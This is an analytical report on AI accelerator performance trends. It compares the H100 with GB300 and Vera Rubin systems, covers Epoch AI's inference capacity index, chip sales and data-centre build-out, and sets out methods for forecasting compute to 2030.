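A GB300 rack can train dozens of times as fast as an H100 server, but a factor of nine comes from having 72 GPUs instead of eight. For models that use all their weights for every token, little evidence suggests that fast links among the 72 GPUs add much more. Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 runs split each layer over only four of a server's eight linked GPUs, because splitting it over all eight would have made the slices too thin for efficient arithmetic.

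Results in Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* support the same conclusion. The fastest cluster of 64 B200s, which come in eight-GPU servers, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in 2.02 minutes. The fastest GB200 rack took 1.60 minutes with 72 GPUs, making it 12% faster per GPU. A GB200's peak speed is 11% higher than a B200's, so the rack's extra links made no visible difference. But this kind of fine-tuning updates only a small set of added weights and needs less communication than training from scratch.

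Mixture-of-experts models could benefit more. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion per token, so GPUs have less arithmetic to do while they exchange tokens and are more likely to sit waiting. Nvidia argues that such models need a large group of GPUs joined by fast links. Vera Rubin's results offer some support, since its links are twice as fast as the GB300's and its largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3. But it gained only 1.4-fold on Qwen3.5, another mixture-of-experts model. The Qwen3.5 test uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, so it measures serving as well as training. Running DeepSeek-V3 on equal numbers of Blackwell GPUs in servers and racks would be a much better test of the links.

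For now, a forecast of training compute can use packages and their TPP, with a separate assumption about utilisation. The measured gain from Hopper to the GB300 equals growth of at least 59% a year from 2022 to 2025, while peak 8-bit speed per package grew 36% a year. Over four more years, those rates would multiply training speed per GPU by 6.3 and 3.4, a much narrower range than the 9 to 142 from the serving benchmarks.

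### Benchmark runs and frontier training

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia. In November 2026, its platform was the only one with results on every MLPerf Training test, and four-fifths of the entries in the main division ran on it. Google (2026) published ten results, but some of those also used Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's engineers tune its entries heavily, and few customers could match them. Even basic details can be uncertain, since Nvidia credits the two-minute DeepSeek-V3 record to GB300 racks on one page and to GB200 racks on another.

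Real training runs are also larger and far longer. Patel and Nishball found 54% utilisation when training Llama 3 405B on 2,304 H100s at 16 bits. Meta, which developed the model, reported 41% on about 16,000. When Meta extended the model to sequences of 131,072 tokens, utilisation fell to 38%, because GPUs had to exchange more data. At 41% utilisation, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about nine weeks, long enough for hardware failures to matter.

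Companies rarely publish such figures for their newest models, and none of the results above covers a run of several weeks on GB300 or Vera Rubin racks. A forecaster who applies benchmark speeds to frontier training could reduce them by about a quarter, the relative drop from 54% to 41%. But that correction is based on one model trained on H100s, and the early faults in the GB200's links suggest that rack-scale systems could need a larger one.

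## Epoch AI's modelled index of inference capacity

Benchmarks cover only the systems that people have tested, and the results depend on how well engineers tuned each one. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, released on 9 November 2026, instead estimates how much work a chip should be able to do. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips using memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives the GB300 roughly 25 times the H100's capacity per chip for running AI agents. The GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's.

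Epoch AI created the index because of differences this large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests.

### What a score means

Because a chip's total output depends on the task and on the speed each user needs, the index holds the workload fixed.

Epoch AI states the scores in GB300-equivalents. The H100 scores about 0.04, so about 25 H100s equal one GB300 on the index. Dividing every score by 0.04 would convert the index to H100-equivalents without changing the ratios between chips.

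The index puts the H100 much further behind than any single specification does:

| Measure | One H100, as a fraction of one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 0.42 |
| Peak 8-bit speed | 0.40 |
| Memory capacity | 0.28 |
| TPP in each chip's best format | 0.26 |
| Inference Performance Index | 0.04 |

The roofline model in the first section can't explain this gap, because it includes only arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that in agent inference a chip can use a small share of both at the same time. The chip is instead limited by memory capacity, which restricts how many users it can serve at once. Communication between chips is the next bottleneck.

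### From specifications to tokens per second

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) shows how to calculate inference capacity from specifications. It estimates how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce if they all served Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. This estimate is earlier than the index and separate from it, and has no explicit term for communication between GPUs.

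It assumes 4-bit weights, which take up 500 gigabytes, and 8-bit caches. Each request has 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and users must receive at least 35 tokens per second. For each phase, the model calculates two times:

compute time = tokens × (weight operations per token ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit speed)

data time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

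Attention, which relates a token to the ones before it, needs more operations as the context grows. The next table shows the times for a GB200 NVL72 with B users and 8,000-token prompts, before any correction for real-world losses.

| Phase | Compute time, milliseconds | Data time, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

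Arithmetic dominates prefill and data movement dominates decode, so an operator can overlap them. While one batch of users is in decode, the idle arithmetic circuits process the next batch's prompts. The total time is then whichever sum is larger:

time per batch = the higher of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

Up to 869 users, data movement is the limit, and each extra user raises total output. Above that, arithmetic is the limit, and output stays at about 667,000 tokens per second. With 25,000-token prompts, the switch comes at only 130 users. (Epoch AI also gives the decode compute time as 0.3 × B in one passage, which would move the first switch to about 1,090 users.)

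Speculative decoding triples decode output for the same number of users. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI therefore fitted three corrections to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, on Nvidia GPUs. In the fitted version, GPUs reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth, and each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The corrections lower the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% also accounts for the time GPUs spend exchanging data. This weakens comparisons between systems, because the same percentage applies to both an eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack.

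The estimates depend heavily on context length. The world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Since prompts 16 times as long cut output by a factor of 40, a capacity figure in tokens means little without the request length.

### Why the H100 falls so far behind

The May figures also show how a 2.5-fold gain in peak speed can become a much larger gain in capacity. Suppose a system runs Kimi K2.6 for agents whose 128,000-token contexts are already in its cache. Each context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. With speculative decoding, each pass through the model produces three tokens per agent, so 35 tokens per second requires a pass every 86 milliseconds. After the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, 81 are left for reading memory at 30% of peak bandwidth. The number of agents is the lower of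 two limits:

memory limit = (total memory − weights) ÷ cache per agent

speed limit = (data readable in 81 milliseconds − weights) ÷ cache per agent

An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for 31 agents, or about four per GPU. A GB300 NVL72 can read 13.9 terabytes in the time allowed, and the weights account for 0.5 terabytes of that. It can serve about 3,000 agents, or 42 per GPU.

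The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a model with half as many weights. "B300" means the same Blackwell Ultra GPU in an eight-GPU server.

| Case | Agents per H100 | Agents per B300 | Agents per GB300 | GB300 ÷ H100 | GB300 ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 3.9 | 50 | 63 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 35 tokens per second | 3.9 | 29 | 42 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 40 tokens per second | 1.8 | 24 | 36 | 21 | 1.5 |
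| 60 tokens per second | none | 10 | 23 | undefined | 2.2 |
| 35 tokens per second, half the weights | 10.9 | 36 | 42 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The calculation leaves out arithmetic, the processing of new prompts and any difference in links, so these ratios are not index scores. They do show how sensitive an H100 score can be to the required speed and the size of the model. Raising the required speed from 35 to 40 tokens per second cuts the number of agents the H100 can serve by more than half, but cuts the GB300's number by only 14%. Above about 45 tokens per second, the H100 server can't serve this model because reading the weights alone takes too long. With a model half the size, the GB300's lead shrinks from 11-fold to about fourfold.

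The GB300 is therefore a better reference chip than the H100 for large models. If the H100 were the reference, a small change in the required speed could double every other chip's score.

Context length affects this comparison less than model size does. As long as memory is still the limit, halving the context doubles the number of agents on every system and leaves the ratios almost unchanged. New prompts matter more, because processing them (prefill) depends on arithmetic. For prefill alone, the GB300's peak advantage ranges from 2.5-fold if all the work needs 8 bits to 7.6-fold if it can all run at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* notes that in recorded coding sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. Agents would therefore gain more from the GB300 than a service that summarises a new document for each user.

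### Separating the rack from the chip

Nexithon Technologies also reports that the index gives a GB300 in an NVL72 rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Both GPUs use Blackwell Ultra silicon, and Nexithon attributes the difference to the size of the fast-link group. Power limits could explain part of it, since the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is 11% higher. That higher speed would account for a factor of 1.11 if arithmetic were the only limit, leaving about 1.7 for grouping, but for almost nothing if memory were the limit.

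The two published ratios put a B300 in an eight-GPU server at about 0.53 GB300-equivalents, or 13 times an H100. The gain from H100 to GB300 then splits into two steps:

25 = 13 (H100 server to B300 server) × 1.9 (B300 server to GB300 rack)

This multiplication is valid if all the scores use the same workload and speed requirement, because the B300's score cancels out. On a logarithmic scale, the larger group accounts for 20% of the gain.

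But that 20% depends on the order of the steps. In the calculation for Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second, changing the chip first gives a factor of 7.5, and moving to a rack gives a further factor of 1.4. If Nvidia had first linked 72 H100s as tightly as it links the GB300s, they could have shared one copy of the weights instead of storing nine, and each GPU could have served 16 agents instead of four. Grouping would then have contributed a factor of 4.2 and the newer chip 2.6. The total is 11-fold in either order. The more memory the weights take up on the old system, the more that system gains from grouping, so there is no single way to divide the gain between chip and rack. The factor of 1.9 applies to a buyer choosing between two systems with Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

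Some other multiplications count the same gain more than once. Multiplying 25 by 1.9 would count the rack's advantage twice, because the GB300 was already scored as part of a rack. Multiplying 25 by the 2.5-fold gain in peak arithmetic speed would also double-count, because that speed is an input to the index. Multiplying 25 by nine, however, is correct for comparing a full rack of 72 GPUs with one server of eight.

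The score per chip can be converted to other units with the power and cost figures from earlier sections:

| Unit | GB300's gain over the H100, peak 8-bit speed | GB300's gain over the H100, index |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-link group | 22.7 | 225 |
| Package | 2.5 | 25 |
| Compute die | 1.26 | 12.5 |
| Watt of rated chip power | 1.26 | 12.5 |
| Watt of server or rack power | 1.72 | 17 |
| Dollar of total cost of ownership | 1.3 | 13 |

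Measuring agent work instead of peak speed raises the gain about tenfold in every row, while changing the unit from package to die, watt or dollar lowers it by a factor of 1.5 to 2. For agents running large models, the choice of measure therefore matters more than the choice among those four units.

A GPU's index score depends on the machine around it, whereas its peak speed is nearly the same wherever its owner installs it. Moving identical GPUs from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks would raise the score per package by up to 1.9 times. A forecaster who extends a trend in scores per package is therefore also assuming that the groups of GPUs joined by fast links will keep growing. As the section on specification sheets showed, Nvidia went from eight to 72 GPUs in one step and has kept the group at 72 since.

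### Checks against measured systems

Measurements support a sizeable advantage for the rack. SemiAnalysis lists results for GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, at 148 tokens per second per user. A B300 in an eight-GPU server delivers 9,932 tokens per second, while a GB300 in a rack delivers 16,193, or 1.6 times as many. This ratio is below 1.9, but it is for one model at one speed, and it varies with both. The rack is also cheaper for this model, since a million tokens costs $0.04 instead of $0.06. For the smaller MiniMax M3, eight-GPU servers delivered more tokens per dollar.

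The 25-fold gain is harder to test because the measurements vary so widely. It lies between the 5-fold gain over the H200 in MLPerf Inference and the 41-fold gain that Mujtaba reports from AgentPerf. A SemiWiki forum summary of an earlier version of InferenceX puts Blackwell's advantage over Hopper per dollar at 9.7 to 65 times, depending on latency, and its throughput at high speeds per user at up to about 100 times that of well-tuned H100s. An estimate of 10 or 60 would also fit within these measurements.

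Epoch AI's May calibration has a similar limitation. The equations matched the 111 runs reasonably well, but Epoch AI had fitted their three adjustable numbers to those same runs. A stronger test would be to predict results for models, context lengths and chips not used in the fit. For the index, the most useful test would be to run a model that nearly fills an H100 server's memory, because small errors have the largest effect on the ratio there.

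A modelled index has an advantage over benchmarks because the analyst can assume equally good software for every chip, but it is hard to decide how good that software should be. doubleAI's threefold gain on B200s suggests that efficiency figures fitted to ordinary software can be far below what a chip can do. The index ratios would stay the same if better software helped every chip equally, but chips may differ, as the L4 and the H100 did in the first section's test of single-user decode.

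This problem is more serious for other companies' chips, because efficiency figures from Nvidia GPUs may not apply to them. Measured results suggest that some of these chips compete well with Nvidia's on cost. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. That test ran Qwen3.5 at 8 bits with single requests instead of agent sessions, so it provides little evidence about performance with long contexts. Many of Google's TPU customers had asked for AgentX results.

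Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, find that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs roughly match the GB300 on cost per token, and sometimes beat it. They credit Trainium3's design as well as Amazon's low hardware costs. These results are compatible with low index scores per chip, because a chip that costs half as much per hour as a GB300 needs a score of only 0.5 to match it per dollar. Ranking chips from different companies by score alone would favour large, expensive packages.

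### Growth in total inference capacity

On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI applied the index to the world's supply of chips. In this follow-up, Li combined the scores with chip sales data and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. In principle, the two totals differ only in the weight they give each chip:

inference capacity = sum of (number of chips × index score)

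8-bit compute = sum of (number of chips × peak 8-bit speed)

Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so average inference capacity per unit of 8-bit speed rose 77% in a year. An error in the number of chips partly cancels in this ratio because it affects both totals, but an error in an index score affects only the inference capacity total.

The 77% could arise even in a simplified supply with only two kinds of chip, the H100 and the GB300. The GB300 has about ten times the H100's inference capacity per unit of 8-bit speed. If total 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold while the GB300's share of it rose from 38% to 76%, inference capacity would grow 4.6-fold. These shares are plausible because Epoch AI estimated that GB200s and GB300s made up roughly 40% of the world's supply by FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The actual supply also includes TPUs, Trainium chips and others, each with its own score.

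In the simplified supply, much of the extra growth comes from the changing mix of chips and can't continue for long. Once GB300s provide 76% of the 8-bit speed, raising their share to 100% would add only another 27% to capacity per unit of speed. After that, inference capacity would grow no faster than compute unless buyers moved to chips with still better memory and links. Vera Rubin may offer that improvement, but one year of 4.6-fold growth is not evidence of a steady rate.

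Nexithon Technologies reads the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 as a sign that workloads, memory and serving software now contribute as much as transistors. The gap reflects memory and links, but the evidence for software is weaker. If each chip keeps the same score throughout the year, better software can't change the growth rate, even though it would let operators serve more agents on their existing chips.

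Sales records also lack some of the information needed to calculate the index. The table behind Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity counts chips by model and quarter, but a Blackwell Ultra GPU's score depends on whether the buyer installed it in a server or a rack. If 30% of these GPUs were in eight-GPU servers, giving all of them the rack score would overstate their inference capacity by 17%.

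The sales table converts chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed, which can badly misstate their value for inference. It counts AMD's MI300X as 1.32 H100s, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 and Nvidia's H20 as 0.15. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has slightly more memory and memory bandwidth. It could therefore serve about as many users as an H100 when memory is the limit, and a measure like the index should count it as far more than 0.15 H100s.

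GB300-equivalents can also be calculated from memory capacity. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs companies could make. They concluded that the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models. Memory suits production forecasts because its supply limits how many accelerators factories can make. But an H100 equals 0.28 GB300s by memory capacity, seven times its value on the index, so adding the two kinds of GB300-equivalent together would give a meaningless total.

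Epoch AI's two estimates of growth in inference capacity also differ. In May, Epoch AI found that arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It projected that inference capacity would grow at the same rate as arithmetic speed for both short and long prompts. The November follow-up found that inference capacity had grown nearly twice as much as arithmetic speed. The estimates may cover different periods and chips, but the treatment of prompts probably contributes to the difference too. In the May equations, every prompt is processed from the beginning, which takes a lot of arithmetic, while real agents reuse most of their context from the cache. If agents account for most future demand, growth in memory and links will matter more than the May projection implies. For services that mainly process new text, growth in arithmetic speed is the better guide.

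## Records of capacity built, and forecasts to 2030

The earlier sections describe trends in computing power per die, watt or dollar. Sales and construction records also cover how much hardware companies bought, so they show how fast total computing power has grown.

### Chips sold and chips running

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not reported any revenue from Rubin by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

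Epoch AI presents the better-known figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022 as growth in the total stock of computing power, but calculated it by fitting a line to quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Adding up the quarterly estimates shows that the stock did recently grow at about that rate. For Nvidia and Google, the only companies with data from before 2024, the total sold since the start of 2022 grew fourfold in the year to September 2024 and 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025.

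All companies together had about 21 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this global stock tripled in a year. It compares chips by their dense 8-bit speed, so a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s.

Nobody counts the chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from revenue and prices. It relies mainly on a volume the company disclosed for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei. Compared with Jensen Huang's totals up to October 2025, its model has too few Blackwell GPUs, as the section on prices noted, but too many from the H100's generation (4.3 million against 4 million). These errors partly cancel, leaving the model's total only 7% lower in H100-equivalents, but having too many old chips and too few new ones makes the model understate growth.

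All these figures count chips sold, and a chip may wait months for a building or a power connection. If the stock of computing power sold grows 3.3-fold a year and every chip takes six months to start work, only 55% of that stock is running. With a three-month delay, 74% would be running. The delay affects the growth rate of running capacity only while the delay is changing. If the delay lengthened from three months to six over one year, running capacity would grow 2.4-fold that year instead of 3.3-fold. A power shortage could therefore slow the growth of usable computing power well before it affected chip sales.

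### The largest machines

Construction records avoid that problem because they describe installed systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and its dataset holds an estimated 10% to 20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. Its growth rates are for the leading systems:

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5 times |
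| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times |
| Power | 2.0 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |

Dividing performance by power gives 25% annual growth in performance per watt, and dividing it by cost gives 32% annual growth in performance per dollar. The growth rate of 2.5 here matches the one in You's sales figures only by coincidence, since this one covers the largest machines from 2019 to early 2025 and You's covers all the chips sold since 2024.

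The largest sites have since grown faster than the study's trend. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for power has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that capacity per watt at record sites has grown by about 43% a year. The rate is lower for OpenAI, at about 33% a year, based on Epoch AI's estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year.

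Announced construction allows an early test of these trends. In February 2025, the largest site, Colossus 1, had 200,000 H100-equivalents. Growth of 2.5 times a year from that level gives 2.9 million by January 2028, and doubling every seven months gives 6.4 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then. Today's largest site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million. Unless another company opens a bigger site, the record will have grown at a rate closer to the slower trend. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could break the record by early 2028 should already be under construction.

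### One year of growth, divided by unit

Epoch AI's data can be used to split one year's growth in capacity into growth in the number of units and growth in capacity per unit, where the unit is a dollar, a watt or a package.

Quarterly spending on AI chips grew 1.56-fold in constant dollars, from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Average performance per dollar grew 1.80-fold, from 1.29 to 2.32 times that of an H100 at its 2025 price. The capacity bought per quarter therefore grew 2.8-fold.

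That series has no watts or package counts. The older sales table has both, but its figures for late 2025 are incomplete, so the last three rows below compare the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Those rows leave out Amazon's first-generation chips, which have no power rating in the sales table.

| Unit | Period | Number of units | Capacity per unit | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, highest TPP | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 2.8 |
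| Dollars, GB300 at its 8-bit speed | Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 2.3 |
| Dollars, 8-bit | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 3.0 |
| Rated watts, 8-bit | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| Packages, 8-bit | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.35 | 2.20 | 3.0 |

Moving the comparison one quarter later lowers 8-bit growth from 3.0 to 2.3. Nvidia had sold no Blackwell GPUs by the third quarter of 2024, so the earlier comparison includes the whole change of generation. By the fourth quarter, Blackwell accounted for a fifth of spending. A growth rate from a single year therefore depends heavily on when a product launches.

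In the dollar rows, a different price assumption shifts growth between spending and performance per dollar but hardly changes the total. The older table uses $25,000 for every H100, while the newer series uses $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025 and adjusts for inflation. For the third quarters, the newer series gives 1.57-fold growth in spending and 1.85-fold growth in 8-bit performance per dollar. Their product is 2.9, almost the same as before. Because the price assumption affects both factors, a forecaster should take them from the same source.

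Capacity per watt rose by 49%, although the GB300 has only 1.26 times the H100's 8-bit speed per rated watt. The rest of the gain comes mostly from changes in which chips people bought. US export rules had nearly ended sales of the H20, which has very low peak speed per watt, and Google bought far more of its efficient TPU v6e. If the H20 is excluded from both quarters, the gain is 38%.

Nvidia's sales show most clearly how putting two dies in one package affects the count. The company sold about 1.07 million AI packages in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, a fall of 3%. But nearly all the later packages held two compute dies, so the number of dies rose by 80%, from 1.07 million to 1.92 million. Total capacity rose 2.9-fold. Multiplying growth in capacity per package (2.9) by growth in dies (1.8) would give 5.3-fold growth, almost twice the true figure.

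### From H100 to GB300 in every unit

The table below lists the GB300's gains over the H100 from the earlier sections. The annual factor is the cube root of each gain, because the two products are about three years apart. The last column extends that growth for four years by raising the original gain to the power 4/3.

| Measure | GB300 ÷ H100 | Factor per year | Four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
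| Compute die, 8-bit speed | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Watt of rated chip power, 8-bit speed | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Dollar of chip price, 8-bit speed | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.8 |
| Watt of server or rack power, 8-bit speed | 1.72 | 1.20 | 2.1 |
| Dollar of chip price, highest TPP | 2.33 | 1.33 | 3.1 |
| Package, 8-bit speed | 2.5 | 1.36 | 3.4 |
| Package, highest TPP | 3.8 | 1.56 | 5.9 |
| Package, measured training speed | over 4 | over 1.59 | over 6.3 |
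| Rack, against four H100 servers in a rack, 8-bit speed | 5.7 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Rack, against one H100 server, 8-bit speed | 22.7 | 2.8 | 64 |
| Package, Inference Performance Index | 25 | 2.9 | 73 |

The same change of hardware gives annual growth from 8% to nearly threefold, depending on what is measured, so most of the rows don't contradict one another. But forecasters go wrong when they extend one of these figures and use the result as a forecast of something else.

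The large gains also depend heavily on the dates used. Epoch AI's sales table lists the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022 and the first Blackwell Ultra sales in the second quarter of 2025, 2.75 years later. Using 2.75 years instead of three raises the four-year figure for the index from 73 to 108 but leaves the figure for 8-bit speed per die at 1.4.

### Four years from the end of 2026

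Trends with more data than a single pair of products give a much narrower range. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 is four years, so the projected gain is the annual factor to the fourth power:

| Trend | Calculation | Gain by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per package, 36% a year | 1.36⁴ | 3.4 times |
| Speed per watt, 40% a year | 1.40⁴ | 3.8 times |
| Performance per dollar, 49% a year | 1.49⁴ | 4.9 times |
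| The same, low end of its 90% interval | 1.36⁴ | 3.4 times |
| The same, high end | 1.66⁴ | 7.6 times |

The growth rate per package is the same in Rahman's long-run trend for 16-bit arithmetic and in 8-bit arithmetic from the H100 to the GB300. The rate per watt describes leading chips, while the rate per dollar describes what the average buyer got. The three central estimates differ by less than the uncertainty in the dollar trend alone, so the choice among these units matters less for peak arithmetic speed than it first seems.

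The rack and index figures of 10, 64 and 73 differ from the others because they extend a step that Nvidia took once, from 8 linked GPUs to 72. If package speed grows 36% a year, a rack would need about 1,350 packages, another 19-fold increase, to become 64 times as fast by the end of 2030. Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra suggest 144 packages. Doubling the number of packages and making each 3.4 times as fast would make the rack 6.8 times as fast.

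The figure of 10 has a milder form of the same problem. It starts from 32 H100s in a rack, so the increase to 72 is only 2.25-fold. Continuing at that pace would require about 210 packages per rack by the end of 2030, which is possible only if engineers can power and cool such a rack.

Larger groups are only part of the issue with the index. The index rose about 13-fold from an H100 server to a B300 server, even though both have eight GPUs, and continuing at that rate for four years gives a 31-fold rise. Much of the 13-fold gain arose because a trillion-weight model nearly fills an H100 server's memory. A model would need about 32 trillion 4-bit weights to fill the same share of a GB300 rack's memory.

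The index could jump again if developers build models far larger than today's. The GB300 could then become as cramped as the H100 is now, and its successors could beat it by a similar margin. Forecasting such a jump would mean forecasting model size, which the index can't do because its workload is fixed.

All these projections describe capacity per unit. If newly sold capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times as high at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. The next table shows how fast purchases would have to grow for that to happen.

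| If capacity per unit grows | Then this must also grow | Factor per year | Factor over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% a year per package | packages sold | 1.84 | 11 |
| 40% a year per watt | power of chips sold | 1.79 | 10 |
| 49% a year per dollar | spending on chips | 1.68 | 8 |

If spending on chips grew 1.68-fold a year from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, it would reach $800 billion a quarter by the end of 2030, or $3.2 trillion a year in 2025 prices. If it grew 1.56-fold a year instead, as it did in 2025, newly sold capacity would rise 29-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. If spending stayed level over those four years, newly sold capacity would rise only 4.9-fold, because of better performance per dollar. The spending forecast therefore matters much more than whether the forecaster assumes that performance per dollar grows 40% or 49% a year.

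### A rack trend multiplied by a chip count

Multiplying the two factors gives a wrong total when they use different units. Suppose a manufacturer sells 720,000 H100s in 90,000 servers one year, and 720,000 GB300s in 10,000 racks three years later.

| Calculation | Number of units | 8-bit speed per unit | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages with speed per package | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Systems with speed per system | 1/9 | 22.7 | 2.5 |
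| Packages with speed per system | 1 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

The last row is nine times too high because its figure for the speed of a system reflects the increase from 8 to 72 GPUs, but its number of systems does not. The error grows when a forecaster extends the trend. Speed per system grows 2.8 times a year, which is 2.1 times the annual growth factor per package, so after four years the total is 19 times too high.

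This error is easier to make without both columns in view, such as when the growth rate comes from a vendor's comparison of systems and the unit count from a report on chip shipments. Huang's count of 6 million Blackwell dies could lead to the same mistake. Multiplying it by 2.5 H100-equivalents per package would give 15 million H100-equivalents, but the correct total is 7.5 million.

### Forecasts in gigawatts and dollars

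Most published forecasts of the AI build-out use power or money, since utilities and lenders plan in those units. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, spending from 2025 to 2032 would total $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. That total includes money spent during those years on the projects finished later.

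Converting 183 gigawatts into computing power requires two further assumptions, the first of which is what a gigawatt measures. A gigawatt of total site power would run about 334,000 GB300s, while a gigawatt of computing-equipment power would run about 468,000. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs seem to fit the second definition better. About two-thirds of the $41 billion per gigawatt pays for computing equipment, which works out to $82,000 per GB300 under the first definition and $58,000 under the second. The second figure is much closer to the $51,000 to $54,000 per GPU that buyers pay for a whole rack.

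The other assumption is how much computing each watt provides. If every chip were as efficient as the GB300, 183 gigawatts would supply 154 million to 216 million H100-equivalents of 8-bit speed, depending on the definition. Efficiency gains of 40% a year from 2025 to 2030 would raise that 5.4-fold, to between 0.8 and 1.2 billion, if all the older chips had been replaced. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their level in late 2025, the world's total reaches about 2.1 billion by the end of 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh covers only the United States, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But even this very large construction forecast is easily consistent with growth slower than the sales trend.

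The property company JLL expects much less. EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* reports JLL's forecast that worldwide data-centre capacity, including data centres with no AI chips, will rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. That worldwide total is only slightly more than Van Nieuwerburgh's US total, which is for two years later.

JLL's forecast also conflicts with the recent growth in chip sales. Chips sold in the year to September 2025 had a combined rated power of 6.8 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for the rest of the site, so these chips would need 17 gigawatts. If that doubled each year, as it did in 2025, chips sold over the next two years would need 34 and then 68 gigawatts. The total of 102 gigawatts is more than the whole increase JLL expects by 2030. The multiplier is probably somewhat high, and operators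 can put new chips in old buildings. Even so, either data centres will grow faster than JLL expects or the power needed by newly sold chips will soon stop doubling.

Forecasts in dollars have to account for limits on funding. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure and, for the first time, more than their combined operating cash flow. The companies will increasingly depend on leases, loans and outside investors. Bogaart and colleagues still project over $1 trillion for 2027. Their February projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of the $156.1 billion the companies spent.

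That trillion dollars gives a rough check on the sales trend. If 60% went on servers, as in Epoch AI's cost model, it would buy 11.7 million GB300s at about $51,300 each, or 30 million H100-equivalents. Two years of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar would raise this to about 65 million. Sales growing 2.5-fold a year would reach about 81 million in 2027. The two figures are compatible, because other companies and governments also buy chips. Sustaining the sales trend after 2027 would be harder, because each further year of 2.5-fold growth requires 68% more spending.

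### Forecasts in FLOP/s and tokens

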